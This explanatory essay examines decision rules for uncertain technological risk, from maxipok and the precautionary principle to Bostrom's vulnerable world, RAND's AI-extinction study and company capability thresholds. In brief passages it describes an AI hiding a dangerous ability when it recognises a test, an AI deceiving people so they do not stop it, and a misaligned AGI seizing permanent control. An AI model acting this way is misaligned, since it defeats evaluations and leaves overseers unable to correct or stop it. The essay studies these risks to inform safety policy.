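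Someone who gave this hopeful story only a 1 per cent chance would still expect a gain of about one century. If the later risk were 1 in 100 million, the expected gain would be 10,000 centuries. A supporter of the astronomical argument can therefore doubt that AGI will make the world safe, as long as they give some weight to the possibility that it will make the world extremely safe. But this brings back Pascal's problem, because most of the value now comes from an unlikely and very good outcome that nobody knows how to check.

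The hopeful story may also be wrong, since AGI could help attackers more than defenders or make a permanent tyranny possible. Even if AGI did end the danger, that alone would not make AI a higher priority than other risks. People would have to survive engineered pandemics and nuclear war to reach the safe period, so a one-percentage-point cut in the chance that either causes extinction before AGI arrives would be worth about as much as an equal cut in the risk from AGI.

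## Choosing policies before a technology is understood

People who build or regulate a new technology often have to act before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Suppose a company has trained an AI system that might be able to guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, and tests have given mixed results. The company can release the system to everyone, offer it only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or withhold it. Researchers have proposed several rules for such decisions, and the rules do not all favour the same option.

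### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom ended his 2002 paper with a rule he called maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb, because people also have other moral aims. It was mainly useful for setting priorities. He feared that money and effort would go to projects that felt better and achieved less, because existential risks cause nobody any suffering today and reducing them brings little emotional reward.

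The following numbers are invented.

| Option | Chance of leading to an existential disaster | Lives saved by medical research |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.03% | 20,000 |
| Checked customers only | 0.01% | 15,000 |
| Lock it away | 0.02%, because a less careful rival fills the gap | 0 |

Under maxipok, the company should sell only to checked customers. If locking the system away carried a risk of 0.0099 per cent, the company should do that instead. This would prevent about 8,000 deaths on average among the 8 billion people now alive, but it would forgo research that could have saved 15,000 lives. The choice makes sense only to someone who also cares a great deal about future generations.

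Maxipok is practical when probability estimates are unreliable, because the company needs to know only which option is safest. People who disagree a hundredfold about the size of the danger can still agree on what to do. In this example, though, ranking the options by safety requires guessing what a rival would do.

Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Vacuum decay that began in a distant galaxy could reach the Earth at any moment, so no action can rule out extinction, and every action has the same worst case. Someone who followed maximin would therefore choose whatever was best on the assumption that extinction was coming. Bostrom said this would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow, and for the company it would mean releasing the system for the revenue.

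### The burden of proof

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Governments adopted a mild form of it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms require anyone who introduces a technology to prove that it is safe.

The mild form would allow the company, or a regulator, to restrict the system before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. Bostrom accepted this form and thought the core of the principle was that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk. He warned that stronger versions, such as rules about who must prove what, could easily become too simple. Under a strong version, the company would have to withhold the system until it had proved that nobody could use it to make a virus. Tests could not prove that,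 because a user might always find a new way of asking.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein among others, is that doing nothing also carries risks. The locked system, for example, might have helped design a vaccine. If every option could lead to disaster, a strict precautionary principle forbids all of them.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price defends an unequal burden of proof by pointing out that people already accept one in ordinary life. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart patients because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price argues that the more harm a mistake could do, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Those who want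 to dismiss the danger from AI therefore have more to prove than those who want to investigate it.

He suggests the record of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. All three of the company's options are at least a thousand times riskier than that. Price's principle is a good reason to spend money on finding out more. It helps less in choosing among options that are all dangerous, because the low bar also applies to the dangers of delay.

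### Keeping decisions reversible

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, people did not know how cars would affect cities and the climate. By the time they understood these effects, whole cities depended on cars.

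Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct once they found a mistake. For the AI company, this means starting with a few customers and running the system on its own servers, so that it can withdraw the system at any time. If it published the model's files for anyone to download, it could not take them back.

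A gradual release is a sensible way to learn about harms that are limited and appear slowly. It works badly if one customer could make the virus before the company noticed. Withdrawing the system can also become difficult, though still possible, once hospitals and software firms rely on it. Switching it off will then do harm of its own, and the company will lose money every day that it stays off.

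### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

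His main example changes one fact about physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, Szilard could have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet only by explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Students would eventually have worked out how to make a bomb for themselves, and a few people would have used one.

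Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the one for existential catastrophe. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

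| Type | How the technology does its damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It has a hidden danger, and people set off a disaster by accident | An experiment with an unforeseen effect |
| 1 | A few people can cause mass destruction | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using it destructively | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first |
| 2b | Many people gain a little by each doing slight damage | Much worse global warming |

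Bostrom thinks most of the obvious remedies would fail against an easily made weapon. One is to reduce the number of people who would want to use it. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and the number needed to ruin civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group would prevent disaster in only about 7.5 per cent of cases, which is similar to the 5 to 10 per cent Bostrom gives.

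He concludes that a general defence would need surveillance good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and a global authority able to make states cooperate. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings live and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or call the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. States would need many years to build it but might have only days or hours to act after a dangerous discovery, so waiting for a clear warning could be fatal.

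Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from revolt, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A permanent tyranny of that kind would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Under maxipok, the Panopticon is worth building only if it removes more existential risk than it creates, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

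Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the proposal an uncritical use of the logic of security. A threat is usually direct and near, like an army at the border, but a risk may be distant and uncertain. Governments that take emergency powers against risks therefore have no obvious point at which to give up those powers. Hobson and Corry also see a danger that a global security elite, within the existing hierarchy of states, would decide what "humanity" needs, and they ask whether its measures might serve the interests of the powerful in humanity's name. Their account makes Bostrom sound more committed to the proposal than he was, but he said almost nothing about its drawbacks, so his paper cannot justify adopting it.

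In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that repression may produce the people surveillance is supposed to catch. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Bostrom's arithmetic also limits the objection, because doubling the number of dangerous people should add little risk if halving it removes little.

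The AI company could use a small version of the Panopticon by having software check customers' requests and pass suspicious ones to its staff. This intrudes much less on people's lives, since they can choose another product, and it may work while only a few companies have systems this capable. It stops working once someone publishes an equally capable system that people can run at home. Governments could then control the physical steps instead. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored firms should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine.

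### Preparing without knowing the hazard

All of these rules start from the dangerous technology. Disaster researchers more often divide a risk into four parts: the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response. An earthquake in a desert is a hazard with almost no exposure. The same earthquake under a city may kill thousands of people or hardly any, depending on how sturdy the houses are and how quickly rescuers arrive. Bad responses can add to the harm, as when countries ban food exports during a shortage.

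Sundaram and Mani describe how researchers have applied this thinking to global catastrophes, work that Beard and Torres associate with the field's third wave. Liu and colleagues (2018) started from the standard formula that risk equals hazard times vulnerability, and pointed out that an extreme value of either could create an existential risk. Avin and colleagues (2018) asked which critical systems a disaster would damage, how it would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. In their asteroid example, people cannot deflect the asteroid, dust spreads around the globe, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply.

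This way of thinking can change which hazards look dangerous. Mani and colleagues (2021) looked for volcanoes near shipping lanes, undersea cables and other systems that the whole world depends on. They argued that even a moderate eruption in such a place could cause failures far away, while most earlier work had considered only supervolcanoes.

The main attraction is that one measure can protect against several hazards. If stored food and a quick switch to other crops halved deaths when sunlight was blocked, they would do so whether the cause was an asteroid impact, a supervolcano or a nuclear war, and nobody would have to predict which was coming. In the AI example, a government that could not tell whether the system would help someone make a virus could still stockpile masks, test sewage for new diseases and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures would be useful in a natural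 pandemic even if the AI system proved harmless.

Governments have been slow to work this way. Sundaram and Mani cite a survey of international governance by Kemp and Rhodes (2020), which found that states usually deal with one hazard at a time, often inadequately, and pay less organised attention to shared weaknesses.

The formula works less well if the hazard can plan. A volcano's strength does not depend on a city's weakness, so reducing either one reduces the risk in proportion. Suppose a country has ten critical systems, and a hazard strikes one at random. Strengthening nine cuts the chance of serious damage by 90 per cent. An intelligent attacker would look for the tenth, so the work might achieve very little until all ten were strengthened. A misaligned AGI might also be running some of those systems, or advising the officials in charge of the response.

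Resilience would still help against such an opponent, because the opponent would need longer to do fatal damage and people would have more time to notice. But food stores and vaccines would not help people who had survived but permanently lost control. The systems approach is therefore strongest against pandemics, eruptions and the accumulating harms of ordinary AI, and weakest against the sudden takeover that most concerns many researchers on AGI.

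### Scenarios and the RAND studies

People can study how a disaster might happen even when they cannot estimate how likely it is. In horizon scanning, a group of specialists suggest developments that may become important, score them privately, discuss the results and score them again. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues used this method on biological engineering in 2017 and reduced 70 possible issues to 20. Scoring privately helps prevent the most senior person from deciding the outcome, but the group can still choose only from developments its members have thought of.

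Ćirković goes much further and proposes a map of possible technologies that would show which inventions depend on which others and where the dangerous ones lie. Governments could then steer research away from a black ball before anyone drew it. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part, because he understands how the main groups of parts work together. But mechanics learn from cars that already exist, and the map would have to include technologies that nobody has invented. A good map would also raise Szilard's problem again, because it would guide anyone who wanted to make a dangerous invention.

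A scenario follows one path in more detail. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), whose work Sundaram and Mani describe, divide the path to extinction into three stages. First, a trigger such as the loss of the world's oil causes global institutions to fail. Civilisation and its technology then collapse, and the scattered survivors cannot adapt and die out. Writing out the stages helps people see where they could intervene. It can also mislead, because adding details often makes a story feel more likely while making it less probable.

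The American research organisation RAND has used both a broad survey and detailed scenarios. The survey came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, in which Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would not count.

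RAND (2024) carried out the assessment by reviewing existing knowledge about AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It found that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been increasing and would probably increase further over the next decade, though it did not expect the danger from supervolcanoes or impacts to grow. The list of hazards follows the examples in the act, and Sundaram and Mani note that the criteria for choosing them are unclear. The act mentions emerging technologies in general, but AI is the only one with its own entry in RAND's assessment. There is no entry for molecular nanotechnology, which Bostrom considered the leading danger in 2002.

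In 2025 a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, asked the narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more real and tangible than "AI doom". His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove that hypothesis. The researchers considered nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

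The team found that causing human extinction would be possible but extremely difficult. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they judged nuclear war and climate change unlikely to do it, and pandemics a bigger threat. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI system would probably have to hunt down the survivors or wait for them to die out. The team concluded that an AI system would need the aim of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, the ability to keep running without human help, and the ability to deceive or persuade people into not stopping it.

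This list is more useful than the overall verdict because governments and companies can watch for each item. The study tested a demanding claim, and failing to find a route certain to cause extinction does not show that none exists. People wrote the scenarios, but a superintelligence might find plans that people would miss, or combine several attacks that humanity might survive individually. The study also covered only extinction, which excludes outcomes where an AI system leaves people alive under its permanent control. RAND did not recommend stopping AI research, but it called for more work on safety and on understanding the risk.

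### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Several AI companies have adopted rules that depend on what a system can do. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new system for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any system that has it. For example, a company might promise that if a system can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, it will offer that system only to vetted customers and tighten security around the system's files.

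Thresholds let people postpone an argument about the future. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both accept the rule, because it requires little until a system crosses the threshold. They still need some forecasts to decide which abilities to test for, to start preparing safeguards before they are needed, and to estimate how far systems will advance between tests. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, as METR's results suggest, it will grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.8 in six months. A company that tests twice a year should therefore set its threshold well below the level of ability it considers dangerous.

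In May 2025, Anthropic faced much the same decision as the imaginary company. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, so it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having decided whether the system had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI did something similar with cybersecurity in 2026. Its framework has a "High" level, for systems that would make existing kinds of severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, for those that could create new kinds. In February, its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treated the model as High as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would be Critical, and it paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and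 OpenAI began releasing the system two days later, limiting its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group. The thresholds led to restrictions, but even the highest one delayed the product only briefly. About seven months passed between the High and Critical ratings, which is little time to invent a new safeguard.

Companies can also change their promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that a pause by the most careful company may only give the lead to a less careful one. But the change also means outsiders can no longer predict what the company will do from the test results alone.

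Test results may settle less than people hope. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system has a dangerous ability. The company's test detects the ability in 80 per cent of the systems that have it and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of those that do not. A clean result then lowers the chance of danger from 10 to about 2.4 per cent. If the system sometimes recognises the test and hides the ability, reducing the detection rate to 40 per cent, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6.9 per cent. Even with the 80 per cent detection rate, an alarm would mean only a 47 per cent chance that the system was dangerous.

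A company therefore needs to decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. If it counts unclear results as passes, the least informative tests will lead to the most releases. Counting them as failures restricts some harmless systems unnecessarily, but the company can lift those restrictions later, whereas it cannot undo a pandemic. Counting unclear results as failures is therefore better for most dangers of this size, as long as the restrictions are not too burdensome. This policy becomes harder to defend if the tests are so weak that every new system fails, because the threshold no longer separates dangerous systems from safe ones.

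Who decides also matters. Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned about them six months earlier, and on the night before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers when NASA officials objected. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch. When the physicist Richard Feynman later asked some of NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

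An AI company that writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and profits from the release has the same weakness. Outside evaluators with full access would help, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included them in his September 2026 call to slow AI development. They can publish an unwelcome result, but the company's managers still decide whether to release the system, unless a regulator or the company's own rules let the evaluators stop it.
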